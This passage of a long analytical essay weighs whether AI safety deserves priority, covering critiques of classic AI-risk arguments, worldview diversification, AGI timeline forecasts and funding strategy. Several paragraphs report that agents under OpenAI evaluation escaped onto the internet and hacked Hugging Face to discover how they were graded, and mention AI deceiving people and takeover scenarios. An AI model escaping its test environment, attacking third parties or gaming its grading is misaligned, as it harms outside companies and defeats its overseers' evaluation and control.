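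Garfinkel therefore examined specific ways AI might do lasting harm. One was *instability*, where competition over AI makes war between great powers more likely. He found this plausible and badly neglected, but researchers hadn't established that AI would be destabilising, and even a mid-sized war might leave little trace centuries later. Another was *lock-in*, where early decisions about AI's design or governance become permanent. He could find few past decisions that had lasted so long, apart from some about major religions, and people would have struggled to predict which ones would turn out well.

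His third category was *accidents*, in which an AI system acts against its designers' intentions and does damage from which civilisation doesn't recover. The published case for worrying about them rested mostly on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and on essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, many of them written before the rise of deep learning. In the standard scenario, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Its owner gives it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible.

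Garfinkel thought this story fitted badly with how people develop AI. It wasn't clear why one system should leap so far ahead. Developers shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming more capable, whereas the paperclip system becomes all-powerful before it receives its goal. And although nobody can write down exactly what humans value, machines might learn it from examples, as they learn to recognise faces without anyone writing down exactly how.

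He took this further in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). According to one classic argument, most of the goals an AI system could have would lead it to do harm, so the systems people build will probably be harmful. Garfinkel replied that most of the possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but we can't infer anything about real aeroplanes from this, because engineers don't choose designs at random. To predict an AI system's goals, we have to examine whether the process that produces the system favours harmless ones.

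He had once found the classic arguments quite convincing. By 2020 his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold, and although he had become more worried about other dangers from AI, the increase was not enough to offset the drop. He compared himself to someone who finds a gap in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but it should not be treated as settled. He wanted a lot of resources to go into finding out whether the risk was real, and he was uncomfortable that so many people were changing careers because of arguments that nobody had worked out properly.

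He nonetheless rated AI work "head and shoulders above most areas" in 2018, because no other cause offered a sure way to improve the far future and probably fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's long-term risks. In the interview he added that interest, talent and connections greatly multiply what a person can achieve in a field. He would encourage a machine-learning researcher who cared about the long term to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). But he wouldn't urge someone with a strong interest in biology to give up work on pandemics for alignment.

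AI safety now receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so neglect is a weaker reason to rank it highly than it was when Garfinkel made his assessment. But the case for worrying about accidents no longer depends on thought experiments, because developers have seen real systems deceive people and break out of test environments. Someone applying Garfinkel's standards today might consider the danger better established than he did, but each new person who joins the field less valuable.

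### How people answered Garfinkel

In 2018, an audience member objected to Garfinkel that AI may be different in kind from a steam engine because it is a problem-solving machine. Garfinkel replied that the strongest reason to think so was that people may hand more and more control to machines until they can no longer take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long time. But he didn't expect it to happen soon, and if the handover took a thousand years, he doubted that people today could do much to shape it. His comparison with 1780 is therefore much less persuasive to someone who expects the handover within ten or twenty years.

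*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response on the discussion site LessWrong, welcomes most of Garfinkel's talk but disputes the importance of sudden jumps. It argues that an AI system could improve gradually inside a closed environment and break out only once it was superintelligent. Garfinkel noted that some safety researchers, including Christiano, expected fairly smooth progress and were still worried.

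Smooth progress ought to help in one way, though. Garfinkel argued in the interview that it would let people see small failures before catastrophic ones and give them time to respond. Some small failures have already happened, including the break-in at Hugging Face. But a warning is useful only if somebody notices it and is willing to act, and OpenAI's developers were slow to notice the break-in.

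The LessWrong post also addresses his point that people can't tell which actions will help in the long run, arguing that even a poor guess is worth acting on if the stakes are large enough. Suppose an action has a 51% chance of making the future better and a 49% chance of making it worse by the same amount. On average it achieves 2% of what a sure success would, which could be an enormous amount of good. But anyone using this argument needs a reason to believe the odds are 51 to 49 rather than 49 to 51, and Garfinkel's examples suggest such reasons are hard to find.

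A commenter on the post argued that there are many separate routes to an AI catastrophe, so anyone who looks closely will probably find at least one convincing. If there were five independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the total risk would be almost 10%. But the routes aren't independent. Most of them, for instance, require people to give AI systems a lot of power, so if people don't do that, most of the routes are blocked at once.

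Garfinkel was wary of arguments that multiply in this way. He warned of *justification drift*, in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons change, and he admitted that he had gone from worrying mainly about accidents to worrying more about instability. Such a shift may be a sign of motivated reasoning, but it may also just mean that people in a young field are learning. It is therefore a reason to check the new arguments rather than dismiss them.

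### Splitting money between moral outlooks

A funder can agree with every factual claim about AI and still hesitate, because it isn't sure how much future generations count compared with people who are ill today, or how much animals count compared with either. In 2016 Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed one answer, which he called *worldview diversification*. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours certain causes. The funder puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible, instead of putting everything behind the one that promises the most expected value.

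Diminishing returns are one reason to split money between causes. Suppose a funder has $600 million to give to two causes and finds the worldviews behind them equally convincing and equally weighty. Each cause receives $100 million a year from other donors, and each doubling of either budget does the same amount of good. Giving everything to one cause would multiply its budget by seven, which is about 2.8 doublings. Splitting the money evenly would multiply both budgets by four, which is two doublings each and four in total.

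This is not enough to justify splitting when the stakes are far higher under one worldview. In the example, the funder should give everything to the first cause if a doubling there is worth at least seven times as much as a doubling in the second, after allowing for the funder's doubts about each worldview. Longtermists claim much larger differences than that. Worldview diversification therefore also needs a rule that no worldview gets the whole budget just because its stakes are very large by its own count. One way to defend this rule is to imagine the worldviews as parties who agree to share the money before they know which of them will have the highest stakes. People who prefer to maximise expected value see the rule as a way of ignoring the answer they have calculated.

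Funding several fields also has practical benefits, because the funder learns about all of them and can expand quickly in one if it changes its mind. Coefficient Giving's split between causes in 2025 looks like the result of this kind of policy.

The argument for diversification is much weaker for individuals. A person who gives $1,000 to a cause with a budget of $100 million barely affects how much good the next dollar does, so she gains nothing by splitting her donation instead of giving it all to the cause she thinks best. Splitting a career is even worse, because most jobs take years to learn, and someone who spends half her working life on AI and half on malaria may achieve less than half as much in each. She can also count on other people to cover the worldviews she passes over. Diversification is a good reason for the community to keep supporting several causes, but not for any particular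 member to avoid AI safety. Members can specialise with less worry if large funders already split their money.

MacAskill comes to a similar conclusion in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He thinks the movement should include people working on many causes, just as a healthy democracy includes people with many opinions. He also thinks each person should decide which worldview they believe and act on it.

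### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill wrote that post to argue against two attitudes he kept encountering. Some people who had moved into AI safety thought effective altruism had served its purpose and could fade away. Others wanted it to go back to global health and animal welfare. His "third way" is the focus on the transition to AGI described earlier, a task he defines much more broadly than AI safety.

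Besides AI welfare and AI-enabled coups, his list of neglected areas includes deciding what character AI systems should have, limiting AI-driven persuasion, protecting democracy, governing space, and preventing people from gradually losing influence without any dramatic takeover. He thinks the AI-related areas outside technical alignment and pandemic prevention are together at least as important as those two. He would like about 15% of people in effective altruism to work mainly outside its traditional causes for now, and 30% or more later.

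He says the main drawback is the lack of places to work. AI safety has fellowships and established organisations, but most of these areas have hardly any, so they can't yet take on many people. He expects that for some time a few people will do the groundwork, while most of the others pursue different careers and prepare to switch. His claim about marginal value therefore applies best to people who can start something themselves. Someone who needs a job with a supervisor and a salary may still find more to do in AI safety.

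The third way also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. MacAskill concedes that his main arguments will seem weak to anyone who thinks takeover is very likely, since nothing else on his list matters much if humans lose control. He says several people who are much more worried about takeover than he is still agree with him to some degree.

He also estimated that the typical member of a university effective altruism group is about 20 and needs around three years to start contributing to AI safety, which from 2025 meant 2028 at the earliest. If AGI came before then, the student's training would have been largely wasted. If it came later, many other problems would still need attention, even after the effort to align the first very powerful systems had ended. He used this to argue against replacing general effective altruism groups with AI safety groups, though he thought there was also a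 strong case for replacing them, because AI safety groups were benefiting from a surge of interest that a general group would miss.

One commenter worried about what would happen to existing work if people kept moving to the newest cause. Building an organisation or a body of expertise takes years, and the commenter pointed to steady successes in global health and animal welfare that didn't depend on new ideas. MacAskill replied that the world is more likely than not to change more in the next two decades than it did in the last two centuries, so it would be surprising if the old priorities were still the right ones.

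That reply shows how much MacAskill shares with the people who put AI safety first. He argues for moving effort from one kind of AI work to others, which gives little support to someone who doubts that AI will transform the world soon. He does allow that it may not. If AGI doesn't arrive within ten years, he expects it to become less likely in any given year after that, because investment can't keep growing so fast. He describes his own focus on AI as a plan for the next five years.

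### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are further from the AI safety camp. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

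Their main argument is that better AI models don't change the world by themselves. Companies have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to learn to use those products, and there is a limit to how fast each step can happen. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

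Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution protects against misaligned AI. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question.

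They also reject the use of probabilities for AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. With AI there are no comparable past cases and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. If this objection is right, the cost-benefit arguments of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley fail, because both start from such a probability.

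But a donor still has to decide where to give, and if she gives nothing to AI safety, she is acting as though the risk were small or impossible to reduce. The asteroid comparison also supports some safety work. Astronomers kept measuring because of a 2% chance, and studying whether AI systems pursue hidden aims is a way to measure AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more money for research on AI risks, as long as more of it goes to neglected questions, such as how criminals actually use AI.

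They disagree most sharply with the AI safety community over policy. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because they think this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They prefer *resilience*, or preparing society to limit the damage whatever goes wrong, for example through early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than misalignment. MacAskill's list includes some of these concerns too, although he expects a much faster transition.

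Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more scornful. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) traces the whole debate to 1990s science fiction and calls it "a scandal" that the dream of a sudden leap to superintelligence still shapes the discussion. An idea's origin is poor evidence about whether it is true, but it may help explain why the idea spread. Garfinkel had a similar worry when he said that AI might get extra attention in effective altruism because it is fun to talk about.

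Narayanan and Kapoor have often had to explain that they aren't dismissing AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told machine-learning researchers, "We're not AI skeptics." He said their framework is correct unless and until something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but that he wasn't very worried about it.

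The incidents of 2026 are the hardest test so far of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's view that the risks of AI lie mainly in its deployment, not its development. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when hundreds of them got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. The agents harmed a company outside the test before anyone had decided to trust them with anything important. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their most substantial writing on AI safety since that essay, and presented their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

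By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had moved closer to the AI safety community on some points. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced their research organisation, STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure progress towards self-improving AI so that society gets an early warning. In their first tests, AI agents wrote papers on open-ended research questions, and expert reviewers rejected them. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models. They still think that how quickly people and organisations can change will determine the pace.

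Their plans now include alignment as one defence among many, and they call resilience the most neglected. A donor who agreed with them would probably give her next dollar to strengthen institutions and infrastructure. She wouldn't need to be sure they are right about superintelligence, since early warnings and better-protected computer systems would be useful either way.

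## How uncertain the arrival date is, and what that does to the value of work now

Much of the disagreement so far is about how soon AGI will arrive. Kaufman's advice to grow slowly, Garfinkel's comparison with 1780 and MacAskill's advice on student groups all depend on it. Informed people expect transformative AI at very different times, and most admit they could be wrong by a decade or more.

### What forecasters expect

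Toby Ord gives his own forecast in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks when AI will be able to take over the world if it is misaligned, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it, since the changes that follow would disrupt them.

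He also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known people who expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be able to match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work.

The latest dates here come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists predicted when most of them would agree that such a system exists.

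| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Could take over the world, and is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% range: 3 to 100 years from March 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports it | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% range: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Panel's experts | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes this century | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |
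| Panel's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it comes this century | |

The median expert on the panel gives an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100. Including the other 20% makes the forecast later than it looks. It implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, with an overall median in the late 2050s. (These figures combine answers to separate questions, so they are approximate.)

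Different definitions explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Kokotajlo's milestone requires at least as much skill as the panel's, since he compares AI with the very best experts, yet his median is 20 years earlier.

The panel also made a short-term forecast that we can already check. The institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had almost reached the level the experts expected for December, with more than seven months to go. This is only one measure, but it is a reason to suspect that the panel's longer-term forecasts are also too slow.

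Ord's main point is that everyone should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, partly because many well-informed people disagree and partly because many of them are very unsure themselves. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord imagines a sensible policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive, which Ord thinks is a pretty good summary of Kokotajlo's view and of his own.

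Expected timelines have also shortened. Ord, citing the policy researcher Helen Toner, notes that 10 to 20 years was a "short" timeline for AGI before ChatGPT and is now what many people with "long" timelines expect. Even if AGI arrives on the panel's median date, a student who is 20 today will be in her mid-forties, with much of her career still ahead.

### What changed during 2026

Kokotajlo now expects AGI sooner than the table shows. In spring, he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their medians for top-expert AI about a year and a half earlier, as they explained in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave slightly earlier dates again. A commenter on it pointed out that Kokotajlo's median was then less than two and a half years away, which puts it no later than early 2029.

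The August update includes a simple model of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI now makes those programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that the milestone comes when they work 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028.

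That date depends heavily on the inputs. If the gain takes ten months to double, the milestone comes in early 2030. It also moves to 2030 if programmers today are only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest believable figure. Some of the evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic employees, whose estimates of their own speed-up are probably biased upwards, according to Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

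They also tried two other methods, based on the length of the tasks AI can do and on AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates would be later if governments slowed it down.

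Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks named people, who tended to move their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. All of those who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These reversals are a reason not to give too much weight to any one year's movement.

The most direct evidence of acceleration came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

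*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

A forecast that put AGI twelve years away at the old pace would shorten to six years if the whole field now moves twice as fast and keeps doing so, or to about eight and a half at 1.4 times the old pace. This correction applies only if the forecast assumed no acceleration. Kokotajlo's forecast already includes AI speeding up its own development, so the finding mostly confirms what he expected. It should matter more to people who expected steady progress, although it provides little evidence about tasks without clear right answers, which may be what delays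 AGI.

### Probability times leverage

A person deciding what to do needs to know how likely each arrival date is, and also how much her work would achieve if that date turned out to be right. The second quantity is called *leverage*. The value of a project is the sum, over all possible dates, of

probability of the date × leverage of the project if AI arrives then

Someone who sees only a 20% chance that AGI arrives before 2030 should still plan mainly for that case if her work would do more than four times as much good then as it would otherwise. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 might do best to prepare for it arriving in 2040 if she can't achieve anything before 2030. Shlegeris uses a rough version of the same calculation: he would probably leave the field if the chance of AGI within 50 years fell below 30%.

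The most common mistake is to plan for a single date. When Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, the current term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and everything later 24%. A plan that works only in the most likely term would therefore fail in 65% of cases. Ord also warns politicians against choosing whichever credible date suits them. If experts give a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below can't ignore the risk just because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

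Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and let people read it. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within those five years, which would make the book too late, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He once ruled out writing another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought there wasn't enough time. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

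With Kokotajlo's 2030 median, the same book keeps a little less than half its value, and with his newer dates it keeps even less. That is a serious loss, but smaller than many people might expect given how close he thinks AGI is. If the book was going to do three times as much good as the author's next best option, she should probably still write it.

The 80% figure is somewhat generous because it counts the book as worthless if AI arrives within five years and fully valuable if AI arrives any later. Many long projects do their good gradually. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009, has attracted more than 10,000 members in 17 years, and it would have achieved far less if AI had transformed the world after six. Ord also points out that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work now and can matter more than the risk of finishing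 too late. He guesses that if a person's best option would otherwise be one that takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time.

Some projects might be useful even if the people who start them don't finish them. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that AI systems could take over unfinished lines of safety research, and that people can direct them better if the early work already exists. Commenters objected that AI companies might not spend computing power on research they don't respect, and that the AI doing the research might not be trustworthy. One commenter thought that short timelines still made such work about a tenth as useful, because of the other work the researchers could be doing. That worry seems fair for researchers who can choose between fields, but less so for those whose skills fit only the long-term work.

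### Should a student take a master's degree?

*Timelines to what?*, a post in the newsletter Multiplier, applies the rule to someone who wants to work on AI policy. She can take a job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would make her 40% more effective per year until the end of 2036, by which point her work experience would matter more.

If she plans around a single date, say the end of 2033, the two options are worth the same. Without the degree she has seven years of work, and with it she has five years that are each worth 1.4 years without it, which also comes to seven.

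The post argues that she should plan around when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since those may come before or after any technical milestone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly agreed with the split in the first row below. The post then weights each period by leverage. Work before 2029 gets triple weight because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. Work after 2036 gets one-third weight.

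| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Weight for leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Share after weighting | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Effectiveness without the degree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effectiveness with the degree | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |

The period after 2036 doesn't affect the comparison because she is equally effective then either way. On the unweighted shares, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. On the weighted shares, going straight to work scores 87 and the degree about 60.

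The result depends almost entirely on how much weight the years before 2029 get. If each of those years counts *w* times as much as a later one, going straight to work scores 15*w* + 45 and the degree scores 63, so the degree is the worse choice whenever *w* is above 1.2. With the full weight of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worthwhile.

The author took the weights from a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. Other assumptions matter less. Even if the advantage of the degree never faded, starting work would still be better with the author's weights. If a student could do half a job's worth of good while studying, the break-even weight would rise from 1.2 to 2.4, and starting work would still be better, though by much less.

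A master's degree can still make sense for some people under the post's argument. The student in the example already has a useful job to go to, but somebody who can't find one gives up much less by studying. A degree is also fairly flexible, according to the post, since it will help with whatever problems exist in 2032. Research designed for AI that arrives in 2040 is riskier, because the researcher has to guess what the technology will look like by then.

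### Are the early years really worth more?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate its own research and development: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. People often prioritize the earliest date because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. But a later date, according to the note, gives the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. If effective altruism's resources grow by 10% to 25% a year, as they have in the past, they will be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large by 2035.

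A further consideration is what happens after a takeover is avoided. Preventing one is worth more if the future would otherwise be good, so the value of the work is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The note's two authors each estimated the second factor by splitting it into four hurdles. Each percentage in the table is the chance of clearing a hurdle, given that humanity has avoided a takeover and cleared the hurdles above it.

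| Hurdle (first author / second author) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
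| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

(The note gives 14% for the first author's total in 2045, but the four estimates multiply to 16%.)

Two authors' estimates of the chance of a very good future differ by a factor of about four, but both are highest if AGI arrives in 2035. Very early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, because progress is faster and institutions have less warning. Very late arrival gives China a better chance of taking the lead, and both authors think extreme concentration of power is much more likely under an authoritarian government.

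On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 55% more if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prepare for 2027 instead only if she could lower the risk in that case by at least 1.3 to 1.55 points.

Which timelines a person should focus on depends on what she has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start immediately, and the field will be short of them if AI arrives soon. The authors think many of them could contribute enough in that time that they should focus on shorter timelines. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. With more time, funders can expand gradually and may be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that humans can still control.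 The authors therefore advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

They give different advice for work that would improve the future only if humans keep control, which includes preventing AI-enabled coups and many of the areas on MacAskill's list. They think an AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so for this work they tentatively favour planning for 2045.

They call these results a rough research note and say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. Several of the estimates are guesses that they can't fully explain. The note is more useful for showing that early dates aren't automatically the most important, and that the advantage of 2035 is fairly small even on their own numbers.

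The master's degree example gives the years before 2029 triple weight because a person can do more to reduce the danger then, but this weight leaves out how good the future would be afterwards. Dividing it by Forethought's factor of 1.3 to 1.55 corrects for this and gives a weight of about 1.9 to 2.3, so the student should still go straight to work. But if early work is only one and a half times as effective, the same correction lowers the weight to about 1, and she should take the degree. This is only a rough check because the periods don't match exactly.

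Forethought's earliest scenario is now about a year away. Someone starting a three-year training course can do almost nothing about it, so she has to plan for later dates even if she thinks the early one is fairly likely.

### How fast to spend, and on what

Donors face a similar choice between spending now and saving. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the community's money for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The table shows the best yearly spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the fund. Two cells contain ranges because the paper gives slightly different numbers for the hard case in different places.

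| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The date matters most when the problem is hard. In the model, a little preparation barely raises the chance of success, a moderate amount raises it quickly, and after that the gains level off. If the problem is hard, a funder with plenty of time can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but saving is pointless when there is little time.

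Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, below the best rate in each of these cases. They also examined whether a funder who expects AGI soon should give up on that scenario and save for the chance that it comes late. Their model supports this only in unusual circumstances, for example when the chance of success is very low at first but rises steeply after a few decades of preparation.

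A rival model in the EA Forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* puts the best spending rate at no more than 5% a year, even if AGI is near. On whether short timelines call for faster spending, its author writes, "Yes. Maybe. If this model is correct. Which it's not." Both models favour spending faster when AGI is closer, but their rates differ too much for a funder to take an exact budget from either. Coefficient Giving plans to spend far more on AI in 2026 than it did in 2025, which is at least a change in the direction they suggest.

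Ord's view of what to work on, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), still holds up well. He argued that because we are nearsighted about the future, a researcher who works on a danger decades in advance may choose the wrong danger or approach, or do something that better tools will later make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

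Other kinds of work, such as correcting a movement's direction, gaining skills and recruiting people, are more valuable early because their benefits have longer to build up. Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on building the movement and choosing its direction, and leaving most of the direct research until later.

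That decade is now over. When Ord gave this advice, he cited surveys of AI researchers with medians of 2040 and 2050, so most of the risk seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. His own median is now about 12 years away, and researchers can study systems that already behave in worrying ways. By his reasoning, direct work should now make up a much larger share of the work. Recruitment still has a place, but new recruits have to become useful quickly or accept that their work may matter only if AGI arrives later.

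### How much of the case depends on the date

The arrival date affects how much AI safety work is worth, but by less than the range of forecasts suggests. A pessimistic assumption is that technical research done today has its full value if transformative AI arrives before about 2038, and only a tenth of that if it arrives later. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reports it, gives at least a 76% chance of arrival by then, so the research's expected value is nearly 80% of its full value. The figure is about 55% on Ord's own forecast and a little under 30% on those of the panel's experts.

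The most and least urgent of these forecasts have medians more than 25 years apart, if we include the chance that AGI doesn't come this century. But the value of the research differs between them by less than a factor of three. The difference in value would be even smaller if we allowed for the chance that AGI arrives too soon for today's research to help, because that chance is highest on Kokotajlo's forecast.

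A factor of three can still change a decision. If a donor thinks AI safety does twice as much good per dollar as vaccines on Ord's forecast, switching to the panel's forecast would make the two about even. The date can also determine whether a particular person should enter the field. If Kokotajlo's latest median is right, a student who needs three years of training has a worse than even chance of finishing before AI outperforms the best experts. She may do better in a job she can start now, even if the training would have prepared her for more important work.

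For most people, though, uncertainty about the date matters more for choosing work within AI safety than for choosing between AI safety and other causes. Experienced people should generally work on the systems that exist now, and funders can plan for the 2030s. The field also needs some people on slower projects, such as founding institutions or training researchers, in case AGI takes longer. Ord thinks people already in the field may be neglecting these projects, while governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival. One person doesn't have to prepare for every possible date, as long as others prepare for the rest.

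Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a poor reason to delay safety work, because the date may stay unclear until it is too late to do much. It is also a poor reason to treat AI safety as the top priority, since urgent work can still achieve very little. Jones made two assumptions about how well safety spending works, and the resulting estimates differed by a factor of about 2,000. A donor deciding whether to give her next dollar to AI safety therefore has much more to learn about what the work achieves than about when AGI will arrive.

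## Whether more work would lower the risk

Every argument for putting AI safety first depends on an additional researcher or dollar making a catastrophe less likely. People doubt this because it may be impossible to tell whether the research is making progress, some of it may increase the danger, and earlier researchers and funders may already have taken the best opportunities.

### Can anyone tell whether the research is making progress?

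In July 2017 Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, told Kaufman he was worried that the AI risk community wasn't solving real problems. He thought its members were drawing conclusions that were consistent with each other, but that nobody was testing them against the world. By Kaufman's account, Littman argued that we can't tell whether this is progress, so it probably isn't.

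The last step looks too quick, but the thought behind it is sensible. An argument can be consistent and still start from a mistake. In most technical fields, experiments rule out bad ideas, and without them researchers keep building on bad ideas as well as good ones. Littman gave MIRI's theoretical work as an example, though he didn't mean to single it out.

Littman raised a further objection in Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He liked more practical research, such as finding better ways to specify what people want from a machine, and did some himself because it was already useful. But he didn't think it helped with the long-term danger, since nobody knew what AGI would look like. He thought AGI was many breakthroughs away, and he doubted that deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) could produce it without new ideas about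 how intelligence works. A researcher could therefore run all the tests Littman wanted on the wrong kind of system.

Peter Hurford made a broader argument in 2013. He agreed that the far future matters most and that people can affect it, but he doubted that they can do so reliably. Common sense about what works has a poor record even where results are easy to check. An American programme that taught reading skills to parents and children sounded certain to raise literacy but had no effect. An early estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and the corrected figure was $326.43.

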